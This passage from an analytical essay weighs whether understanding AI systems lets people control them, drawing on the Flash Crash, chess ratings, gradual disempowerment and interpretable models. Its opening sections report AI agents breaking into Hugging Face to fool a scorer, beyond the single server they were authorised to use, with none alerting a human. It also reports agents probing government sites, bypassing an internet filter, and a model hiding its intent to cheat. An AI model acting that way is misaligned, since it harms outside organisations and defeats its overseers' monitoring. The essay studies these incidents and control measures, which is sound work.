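The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30. METR warns that these two motives are often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined in hoping to find something useful to share.

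METR itself points out most of the weaknesses in this evidence. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it described how an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR's staff did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. The 100 agents also all joined in the same hour, so agents that joined earlier may have had other reasons. A chain of thought can also leave out a real cause of an agent's decision.

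Even without what the agents wrote about themselves, their actions support the conclusion. For more than a day before the attack, most activity on the board was about ways to fool the scorer. Some agents ended their runs early so that a script they had planted could report how the scorer started up. Agents that were only looking for answers would have had no reason to do that.

The transcripts leave little doubt that the agents recognised the limits they were breaking. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another conceded that the attack was outside its task and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. The agents wrote this reasoning in plain English during the attack, but OpenAI was running the test without any monitor on it, so nobody was reading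 it.

### What the motive changed

People still disagree about the motive. *Deviant Machines* sets out three accounts, and notes that nobody disputes who carried out the attack. Hugging Face concluded that the agent was looking for solutions to cheat with. METR emphasised the scorer. In one account, OpenAI accepted that most agents already had the right flag, and called their attempt to satisfy an imaginary check "a failed metagame". But OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as METR's findings, still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions.

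The difference would matter to anyone choosing a remedy based on the agents' motive. Hiding the answers would help if the agents wanted them, but would do little good if the agents already had the answers and wanted to fool the scorer. Telling them that nobody would check their methods might even have prevented the attack, but they would then have cheated on the test and OpenAI would have learned nothing from their scores.

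Most of OpenAI's remedies don't depend on which account is right. The company has isolated its tests more tightly, widened its monitoring of chains of thought and changed who responds to alarms. It also found a remedy by experiment, without needing to settle what the agents were after in July. When it gave models the instructions and software that its customers' versions use, their tendency to break into infrastructure during the test fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons.

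Learning how training had produced the behaviour was more useful. OpenAI searched the records of past training for similar conduct and found an agent that had been asked to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent had broken into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and training rewarded the copy as a success. Another agent, which had no legitimate way to give a post a required time stamp, took control of the machine to do so. This sort of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. In response to the causes it found, OpenAI now plans to set limits on misbehaviour during training that trigger a response when crossed, and to train agents to resist messages that other agents send through unofficial channels.

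METR could not examine this question because OpenAI had limited its inquiry to seven others. Other researchers have begun to test the causes independently. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first step of the incident and found the same behaviour. Agents that could not finish a task asked for help on a channel that nobody had assigned to them, while in one comparison condition none of 70 agents did. The replication covers only that first step, and asking for help is much less serious than attacking another company.

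### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pauses

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The reported reason concerned only the model's behaviour and included no finding about its aims.

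That seems sensible, because a customer whose agent enters the wrong database suffers the same damage whether the agent misread its instructions or ignored them. The explanation may matter later, since clearer instructions might fix a misreading, whereas a habit that training has rewarded probably needs more training to remove. OpenAI also gave up less by this decision than it might seem, since it had begun rolling out an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks before.

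In September OpenAI also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, with some exceptions. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. On either account, OpenAI responded to what the agents had done. It said it would resume when it was confident of having additional safeguards, and did not make resuming conditional on explaining the agents' conduct.

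Anthropic's case is similar. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes how three of the company's models broke into real organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. The known fault was in the tests, so the company could correct it without knowing the models' motives. But correcting it would not show whether the same models would break into an organisation in another setting.

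### Learning and telling

A developer can also delay telling the people its model has harmed. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public a day later (OpenAI, 2026). The long delay was in finding the connection, which happened 55 days after the message board was first seen inside OpenAI.

Other delays came after the developer knew of an incident. The developer knew in August about the incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September. Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July covered tests that went back to April, though part of that time may have passed before anyone at the company noticed.

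People affected by an incident mostly need to know what happened, but a company may delay telling them while it investigates the model's reasons. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, the useful information was a list of stolen credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face could compare the list with its own records without knowing anything about scorers. Likewise, a government that runs a health portal cannot check whether anyone has altered or copied its records until the company tells it what happened.

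Publicity may itself lead to action. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's September pause came hours after it disclosed the probing of government sites. If those incidents prompted the pause, OpenAI acted weeks after learning of at least some of them, and its understanding of them had not obviously changed. If the incident of 20 September prompted it, OpenAI acted within days.

### Commercial pressure and the case for motive

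In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous capabilities. In the old version, it pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

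This change weakens the link between understanding and action. Suppose Anthropic's researchers proved that a new model had a dangerous aim, and a rival had an equally capable model. Under the old pledge, the proof would have been a strong reason to pause unless the safeguards could contain the aim. Under the new policy, the company would not be committed to pausing, because the rival's position would also count. The usual defence is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. This is a serious argument, and better interpretability would not answer it because it applies however good the evidence is. Anthropic may still stop some of its work without having promised to, as it did when it paused training for weeks in August.

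Commercial interests also limit what anyone finds out. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning and removed details of how it had trained the research model. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. But its staff acknowledge that, while drafting the report, they considered whether a harsh one would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

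There is still a reasonable case for asking developers to investigate motives. Amodei argued in 2025 that compelling evidence of danger might allow companies to slow down. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and to investigate the motives behind the worst of them, including how training produced those motives. An explanation can give people reason to expect a repeat of what looks like a one-off technical fault, and it can persuade those who would otherwise dismiss a break-in as a badly configured test. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

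The events of 2026 only partly support this view. Knowing the reasons helped OpenAI decide what to change in training and led it to treat such incidents as a matter for alignment researchers as well as security staff. There is no clear case of a developer stopping something because it learned the motive.

Under OpenAI's new procedure, when an alarm is severe enough to page staff and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they cannot yet explain it. OpenAI believes its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But an alarm did reach the staff on call on 27 June, and they let the run continue, so the rule for responding to alarms matters at least as much as the monitoring.

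As an invented example, suppose that 5 alarms in 100 are genuine. In half an hour, staff can prove that 2 of those 5 are dangerous and that 80 of the other 95 are harmless, and they never clear a genuine alarm by mistake.

| Rule | Genuine dangers stopped | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop only if staff prove danger | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| Stop unless staff prove it is harmless | 5 of 5 | 15 |
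| The same, with explanations that clear 90 harmless alarms | 5 of 5 | 5 |

Under the rule that staff must prove danger, three real dangers continue because nobody could explain them in time. Under OpenAI's rule, work pauses when staff lack an explanation, and better explanations cut needless pauses from 15 to 5. This reduction matters because managers under commercial pressure will be tempted to relax a rule that keeps interrupting harmless work.

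## Can people understand a system and still lose control of it?

In June 2026 OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test in which agents were using a message board, but chose not to. It is a harder objection to relying on understanding that people may know a system's reasons, want to stop it, and be unable to. The system may be too fast or too strong for them, or they may depend on it too heavily to give it up. The people who understand it may also have no power over it, or may use what they know to do harm. Each of these arguments needs its own reply, because a remedy for speed would not make people less dependent on the system.

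### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and rebounded within about 36 minutes, in what became known as the Flash Crash. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it together. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), places the start in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was then worth about $50,000.

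At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule is easy to understand and shorter than the loan formula.

According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the price of the E-mini fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. By then the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' waiting orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

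People took far longer to explain the fall than the market took to recover from it. The two agencies had a preliminary report ready after 12 days (SEC, 2010). The final report is dated 30 September, 147 days after the crash, and even that was incomplete. In April 2015 the CFTC (2015) announced charges against a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, alleging that he had helped create the conditions for the crash. He admitted his part more than six years after the crash. Researchers have also disputed how the fund's program placed its orders. One market-data firm argued that the program never submitted orders that would trade immediately, while two academics found that about half of its orders were of this type.

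Wiener had feared that people would understand a machine's work only after it was finished, and that happened here. The computers' speed was only part of the difficulty. Thirteen minutes is long enough to switch off a selling program if someone knows which of the many programs in the market to switch off, but working out what was happening that afternoon took much longer than the time available.

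### What no single rule reveals

In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said there was "no one culprit". European economic news had made traders nervous all day, and sellers were already struggling to find buyers when the fund's program started. Other programs then spread the trouble from market to market.

In the later version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade to compare 6 May with the three days before it. The fastest trading firms bought and sold in the same relation to price changes during the crash as on the calm days. Someone who had studied their programs on 5 May could have correctly described how they would behave on 6 May and still not have foreseen the crash. The same trading behaviour that slightly sped up price changes in a calm market made the fall worse when buyers were scarce. These firms and the slower market makers,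 who also buy and sell throughout the day, were willing to hold only a few contracts. Together they never held more than 6,000 net, while the fund was trying to sell 75,000.

A simplified model shows how harmless rules can combine badly. Suppose that 10,000 contracts change hands every minute for ordinary reasons, and that each contract the fund's program sells goes through *k* trades before it reaches somebody who wants to keep it. If V is the volume in one minute, then

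volume in the next minute = 10,000 + k × 0.09 × V

The numbers below are invented, apart from the 9 per cent.

| Trades per contract sold (k) | Volume in minute 1 | Volume in minute 5 | Volume in minute 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 17,800 | 18,200 |
| 12 | 10,000 | 58,700 | 144,900 |

When k is 5, volume settles at about 18,200 and the program sells about 1,600 contracts a minute. When k is 12, the program's own sales raise the volume, which makes it sell faster, and in the tenth minute it sells about 11,200. This change happens at about k = 11, where k × 0.09 passes 1. The fund cannot find k in its own rule, because k depends on how other traders behave, and the other traders' programs contain nothing about 9 per cent. Even if each firm published a complete and faithful rationale, nobody would see the crash in any of them.

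To foresee the combined effect of many decisions, people have to study them together, for example by simulating a whole market. This differs from understanding one system's reasons, and interpretability research on single models does not provide it.

### Limits placed in advance

The five-second pause is the best answer to the argument from speed. The exchange had understood that falling prices can trigger further sales, though it had not foreseen the fund's sale. Many traders leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. In a thin market these sales push the price down to the level of the next stop orders, and so on. The exchange therefore programmed its computers to pause trading whenever this chain would take the E-mini more than six index points (about half a per cent) from its last price. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel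 orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price.

Nobody needed to know who was selling or why, because people had studied the market beforehand, when they had plenty of time, and used that understanding to decide where to set the limit. This approach works against fast systems in general, since a limit can act as fast as the system it restrains.

A limit on one system can fail to stop damage from spreading through the systems connected to it. CME Group, which owns the exchange, testified that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause, while the stock market, which had no such device, kept falling steeply. CME Group was defending its own product, but the regulators' figures also show severe trouble in shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. Many of these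 trades came from ordinary customers' orders.

Even a suitable type of limit can also be set at the wrong level. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisers thought the five-second trading pause had worked well but might not be long enough another time. The pause gave buyers time to return, but if none had, the price would have kept falling afterwards.

The fund's program also made no attempt to get round the pause, because it could not detect it. A system that looks for other routes to its goal will treat a limit as an obstacle, as OpenAI's agents did when staff closed the first message board and they set up another. People have to foresee every route such a system could take, and from its aims they can learn only that it will look for one.

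Understanding a disaster after it happens still has some value if people can recover from it. The explanation of the May 2010 crash came too late to prevent it, but regulators could use it to prepare for the next one. FOW reports that the SEC was considering a rule for shares that would confine trading to a price band after any sharp move within five minutes.

### Losing to a program that hides nothing

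An amateur chess player knows exactly what a chess program wants, which is to checkmate her. She loses all the same. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a formula that predicts how badly, from the difference in the two players' ratings. It counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If D is the opponent's rating minus hers, then

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

A strong club chess player might be rated 2000, and only a few people in the world reach 2800. If she plays a program rated 2800, the rating difference D is 800, and her expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10²) = 1 ÷ 101, or about 0.01. In a hundred games she can expect about one point, for example from two draws and 98 losses.

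| Program's advantage in rating | Her expected score |
|---|---|
| −400 (she is stronger) | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.09 |
| 800 | 0.01 |

People can know a system's aim perfectly and still not know what it will do next. A player facing a much stronger program, for example, can predict the result almost with certainty but not the program's moves. If she could find those moves herself, she would be as strong as the program.

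A chess player facing a stronger program would do much better if she could read its calculations during the game. The program works out the best replies to its own moves, so she could play those. This is the most favourable case for interpretability, because the weaker side can use the stronger side's calculations. It depends on her reading them correctly before her time runs out and being able to carry out the reply. In chess she only has to move a piece, but elsewhere a reply might require an army or a working power grid.

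Suppose a defender faces one of six equally likely attacks, each needing a different defence, and has time to try only one defence. She lacks requisite variety, which here means the capacity to meet whatever her opponent does.

| | She has 2 of the 6 defences | She has all 6 |
|---|---|---|
| She does not know which attack is coming | succeeds 1 time in 6 | succeeds 1 time in 6 |
| She knows which attack is coming | succeeds 1 time in 3 | always succeeds |

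Perfect knowledge can only double her chances if she has two defences, but it turns a poor chance into a certainty if she has all six. Understanding therefore helps people most when they already have the means to act on it, and someone who only learns more about a much stronger opponent soon stops benefiting.

In chess both sides have the same pieces, but the player lacks the ability to find good moves. Chin and colleagues count this as a shortage of variety, like that of the heater set never to run at full power. They count a shortage of reaction time or reach the same way. The supervisors of 2010 lacked reaction time, so the arguments from speed and from power are more alike than they seem.

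In a takeover, people might know exactly what an AI system was trying to do, and that it was about to override them, and still be unable to stop it. The chess comparison exaggerates this risk in some ways. Chess players start with equal forces, but people start with nearly all the factories, laws and police, and even in chess a player with an extra queen can hold out against a much better opponent. People can also choose not to build or use the system. Both advantages are greatest before a system becomes strong or widely used. The comparison holds only if the system opposes people, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a capable AI need not seek power or resist intervention.

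### Correcting a system while it is weak

The most promising reply to the argument from power is that developers who understand a system early enough can change it without having to beat it. The programmer of a chess program can edit it even if she loses to it every time. In the same way, a developer who finds an unwanted aim in a model that is still in training can change the training.

Timing therefore matters. Suppose a chess program is rated 400 points below a player and gains 100 points a month. After four months the two are level, and most of the time in which she could reliably win has passed. After eight months her expected score has dropped from 0.91 to 0.09. Nobody can measure an AI system's ability to resist correction on a scale like this, but the example shows how quickly a steady gain can turn a large advantage into an equally large disadvantage.

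Sienicki and Sienicki express the same concern as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, evaluate, constrain and interrupt them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The change in G, which is capability minus control, doesn't show whether people are still in control. If capability rises from 20 to 45 in a year on some invented scale, while control rises from 60 to 70, G goes from −40 to −25. People still have a margin, but at the same rate it would run out in about another 20 months. If G instead stays at 10 for years, the arrangement has been unsafe all along, although nothing is getting worse. No agreed scale exists for either quantity, so nobody can calculate the margin for a real system, and people could use it up without noticing.

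Developers can't correct an aim early if the model hasn't developed it yet. The probing that OpenAI later discovered in its records became more common during one training run, so an early check would have found less of it. A check's result applies only to the model as it was at that moment, so developers have to repeat the check whenever they train the model further.

Understanding also fails as a safeguard if the correction removes the sign of a bad aim but not the aim itself, as when an OpenAI model learned to hide its intention to cheat. A developer who inspected the model again might mistakenly think it had improved, and so let it become more capable. Detecting this requires a second method of inspection that was not used in the correction.

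Finally, a developer can edit only the copies of a model that it holds. If it has published the weights, other people may still be running the old version after the developer understands the fault. Those copies do not become more capable on their own, but their owners can train them further.

### Seeing it happen and carrying on

Both replies assume that people will use the time they have. The argument from dependence is that they may depend on AI too much to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a sudden attack, a secret plot or any AI system disobeying its owner.

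They begin by asking why economies and governments serve people at all, however imperfectly. Part of the reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The larger part, they argue, is that these institutions cannot function without people. A person in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of others did useful work for wages, and because the seller wants the money she earned from her own work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this has often led them to educate people and extend political rights.

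If AI systems do most of the work, a government that lives on taxes from AI companies' profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a *relative* loss, in which people stay well off but have less and less say, from an *absolute* one, in which they cannot secure basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. A relative loss would be hard to see in the usual economic figures, which might look excellent.

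Would people not notice, and stop it? Kulveit and colleagues answer that they may notice and still find it hard to stop, because those who hold out lose their place to those who do not. The reasoning works for two competing firms that each have to decide whether to keep human supervisors over their AI systems. These profits are invented:

| | Rival keeps its supervisors | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
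| Firm keeps its supervisors | 10 | 4 |
| Firm drops them | 12 | 7 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns more by dropping its supervisors. It earns 12 instead of 10 if the rival keeps its supervisors, and 7 instead of 4 if the rival drops them. The rival reasons in the same way, so both firms drop their supervisors and end up in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, earning 7 each when both could have earned 10. This happens even if the two managers perfectly understand the table and their AI systems, because better explanations don't change the payoffs.

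A law could change these payoffs. With a fine of 4 for dropping supervisors, a firm that dropped them would earn 8 instead of 12, or 3 instead of 7, and keeping them would pay better in either case. People who understand the problem could act together through governments to pass such a law, as they have with pollution. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profit on influencing politics and public opinion. If they get the fine reduced to 1, dropping supervisors pays 11 or 6, and the law has no effect. The more the firms earn from AI, the more they can spend on keeping the fine low.

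The two-firm table also makes the argument look stronger than real markets would. Customers may pay more for a supervised product, and a firm that drops its supervisors may have an expensive accident. Kulveit and colleagues' case is theoretical, and nobody has observed the whole process. They argue that AI differs from the loom or the calculator because it could replace human thinking in nearly every task instead of a few, and much of their case depends on whether it does.

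*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose their influence. The criticism is fair, because AI development depends on chip factories, electricity, investors and paying customers, and a society in which most people are losing their incomes may not keep all of these going. But an interruption might not restore people's control. It could as easily leave them with broken institutions, which would also be a loss of control if control means being able to achieve one's goals.

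Sienicki and Sienicki reply more usefully that delegation is not the same as permanent loss of control. People who hand over decisions may keep the right to take them back, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Understanding helps people check whether each of these still exists. A hospital could ask every year whether its staff could still read scans if it switched off the program that now reads them.

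This protection weakens as people lose the skills it depends on. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that they think machines will soon have. A hospital that has trained no radiologists for fifteen years keeps the legal right to stop using its diagnostic program but has nobody to do the work instead. Its managers may know exactly why the program makes each mistake and still use it because the alternative is no diagnosis. Once many hospitals are in this position, none of them can fix it by hiring. The reply holds only as long as people pay to keep an alternative they seldom use, and a competitor who doesn't will have lower costs.

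### Knowing without power

Explanations may also reach people who lack the power to act on them. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithmic systems to account, and one is that it can be disconnected from power. An organisation that feels no shame, or loses no money, when its conduct is exposed can carry on as before. People who see the wrong continue may become more cynical and give up trying to change it. The companies that trade in personal data have so far withstood repeated demands for openness.

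Disclosure also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information. An organisation can make this harder on purpose by releasing so much that nobody can find the part that matters. They give the example of a body that answers a request for its records by printing all of them on hundreds of reams of paper. A company could do the same with a model by publishing all of its billions of weights, without hiding anything.

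A loan applicant can understand a lender's decision without gaining any control over it. Suppose that every lender in her city uses the same formula and explains it to her fully and accurately. She now understands why she cannot borrow, but if she cannot change the formula, complain to anyone who can, or go to a lender that uses a different one, she has no more control over her life than before. The lenders' engineers understood the formula all along, but they were not the ones it affected.

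Other people may use their understanding of a system against everyone else, as Sarao's case from the Flash Crash shows. Every trader in the E-mini market could see the price and size of the orders waiting within ten price steps of the last trade, though not whose they were. The CFTC charged Sarao with *spoofing*, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to create a false impression of supply or demand. Spoofing works only because other traders can see the waiting orders and respond to them predictably. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) records that he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the orders on 6 May 2010 and creating artificial prices on several days. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. How much he contributed to the crash remains uncertain.

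Knowledge of AI models could be used in the same way. Anthropic used steering to make a model less aware that it was being tested, and somebody with access to a model's weights might use it to weaken the model's reluctance to help with a crime. An outsider who knows exactly which features a bank's program looks for can tailor a fraudulent application to match them.

Ananny and Crawford still favour understanding. They write that a "system needs to be understood to be governed", in as many ways as possible, and they propose treating each limit as a design question. If shame has no effect on an organisation, for instance, rules for accountability should deal with the imbalance of power that protects it. If even the people with full access cannot explain a system's failures, somebody should ask whether to delay it, or whether to build it at all. They also recommend examining the people and organisations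 around a program as well as its code. The crash of 2010 supports this, since inspecting the fund's program alone would not have revealed the danger.

The most direct remedy is to give people power along with knowledge, as EU law does when it gives a refused customer both an explanation and the right to contest the decision. But informing everyone affected can conflict with preventing misuse, which calls for telling fewer people. Disclosing different information to different groups partly avoids this conflict. Those affected mostly need to know what a system does to them, and can usually learn this without the details an attacker would want. A small number of auditors with the legal power to order changes can be given access to the inner workings.

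That arrangement fails if the auditors depend on the company they are inspecting. METR's staff depended on OpenAI in this way and could not order it to change anything.

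## Can people control a system they do not understand?

For decades, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it helps. In both cases people reliably got the effect they wanted without knowing the mechanism. If the same is possible with AI, people can control a system without understanding its reasons.

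The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. He argued that doctors could trust aspirin because they had seen what it did, and that the evidence for a medical treatment is often sounder than the theory behind it. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because theory suggested this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Researchers stopped a trial of high-dose vitamin supplements in people at high risk of lung cancer early because those taking the supplements were dying at a higher rate than those who were not.

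London would treat a diagnostic program much like a drug. Regulators would allow it only for particular tasks, after its makers had tested it on varied groups of patients and compared it with ordinary care in a trial. Hospitals would then keep checking its accuracy. If the program is more accurate than the alternatives, rejecting it because nobody understands how it works means missed diagnoses. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

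One of London's examples also reveals a difficulty. A neural network trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was right because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the network to decide who needed intensive care might have turned them away. London replies that the hospital should use the network only for the task it has been tested on, which was predicting deaths under existing care. The advice is sound, but a test on past records would not have revealed the danger, because the extra care had already lowered the deaths in those records. A trial in which the network decided who got intensive care would have revealed it, but some patients would have died. Someone who knew how the network treated asthma could have seen the problem beforehand.

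### What people do with an accurate black box

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers London by pointing out that clinicians may prefer readable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that a program doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) argues more broadly against judging a system by its accuracy alone. Buijsman grants, for the sake of argument, that only results matter, then examines the results people get when they work with accurate systems they cannot understand.

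In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, saw the verdict of a program that was right 86 per cent of the time, and could then change their answers. Although they earned more for correct answers, they were right only 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for people who had no program. When they disagreed with the program, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time.

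Other people trust such systems too much. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with a program's help. Recruiters given a program that was 85 per cent accurate made worse decisions than those given one that was 75 per cent accurate, because they put in less effort.

Explanations might not have solved either problem. Buijsman concedes that current methods of explaining AI do little or nothing to improve people's decisions. He blames the methods, since people who saw the explanations were usually no better at predicting what the system would do. But in the experiment with New York flats, the people who predicted the model better were still worse at correcting it. A study in which people solved puzzles with a chatbot's help supports Buijsman better. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it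 after it became less accurate.

He also argues that opaque systems are harder to contest and improve. A refused applicant can correct a wrong figure in her file, but she cannot challenge reasoning that nobody can show her. Developers also find it harder to prevent a mistake from recurring when they cannot see what caused it. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway. People could guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour, but most mistakes are harder to diagnose.

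Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still produces better decisions, an argument based on results gives no reason to reject it. He therefore recommends giving such systems jobs that leave the final decision to people. One program for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests which further tests would make a diagnosis more certain, and the doctor then bases her diagnosis on tests she understands. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined scans independently, and either could refer a woman for more tests. This arrangement detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists, with less work. New Zealand's claims program followed the same principle, since it could accept claims but not refuse them. In all three cases people can explain the decisions that matter most without explaining the system.

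### Robbins's catch

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) also argues that decisions, not systems, need explaining. Robbins would ask his daughter why she hit her brother, but he doesn't need a reason when she starts dancing. A bank's fraud detector can lock a card without giving an explanation, because the customer can quickly confirm that the payment was hers.

For decisions that do need explaining, such as refusing a loan, Robbins argues that an opaque program is unnecessary. If a lender's program explains that it refused an applicant because she is short and lives in a particular neighbourhood, the lender can reject this explanation only if it already knows which reasons are acceptable. But a lender that has a list of acceptable reasons, such as income and debt, can write them into an ordinary program instead.

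People can know which reasons are acceptable without knowing the exact formula for a decision. A lender may be sure that debt matters without knowing whether to multiply it by 2 or by 3, and may want a machine to work that out from past loans. People can also recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. One neural network that read chest X-rays relied partly on the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of X-ray machine. A radiologist can reject that reason even if she cannot fully describe what she looks for.

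Robbins is more convincing when he says that some faults are failures of performance, which people can find without any explanation. His example is a program that outperforms dermatologists at spotting cancerous moles but does badly on dark skin. Testing it separately on patients with dark skin would reveal this. However, he judges the program low-risk because a false alarm leads only to a biopsy, and he does not consider the cancers it misses.

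### Models that people can read

Robbins leaves a choice between rules that people write and systems that nobody can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes another option, in which a machine learns from data but has to produce a model in a form that people can follow. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and the company keeps the calculation secret. An algorithm called CORELS learned a much simpler model from data on defendants in Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

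- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

A short list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested was about as accurate on the Florida data as the COMPAS risk score. Anyone can see that the list uses age and sex, and can object to that. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

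Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If a clerk has a 1 per cent chance of mistyping each of 130 answers, and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

CORELS searches for the list of rules with the lowest cost, where

cost = share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

and λ sets how much accuracy its user will give up for a shorter list. For example, suppose that three rules get 35 per cent of cases wrong and 20 rules get 30 per cent wrong. With λ = 0.01 the costs are 0.38 and 0.50, so the short list wins. With λ = 0.001 they are 0.353 and 0.32, and the long list wins.

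Rudin objects to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. If the second model always agreed with the first, people could use it instead. If it agrees only 90 per cent of the time, it misrepresents the first model in one case in ten, and nobody knows which. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make a clinician and an AI system more accurate together. Rudin would prefer a law that forbids black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. A milder law would only require companies to report how accurate a readable model would be.

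Rudin's case is strongest when the data already come in meaningful columns, such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on the same data. A general-purpose language model takes in text, which has no such columns. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, models designed to be readable typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks. Rudin's proposed law would not stop a company from selling one of today's leading chatbots, because no equally good readable model exists.

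The most ambitious attempt to close the gap comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds readable models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. They labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts and added a layer that expresses the score of each possible next word as a sum:

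score of a word = contributions of the known concepts + an unlabelled remainder

In an invented example, if the concept "debt" contributed 2.1 to the score of the word "refuse", "formal letter" contributed 0.4 and an unexplained remainder contributed 0.5, a reader could account for 2.5 of the total of 3. Developers can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

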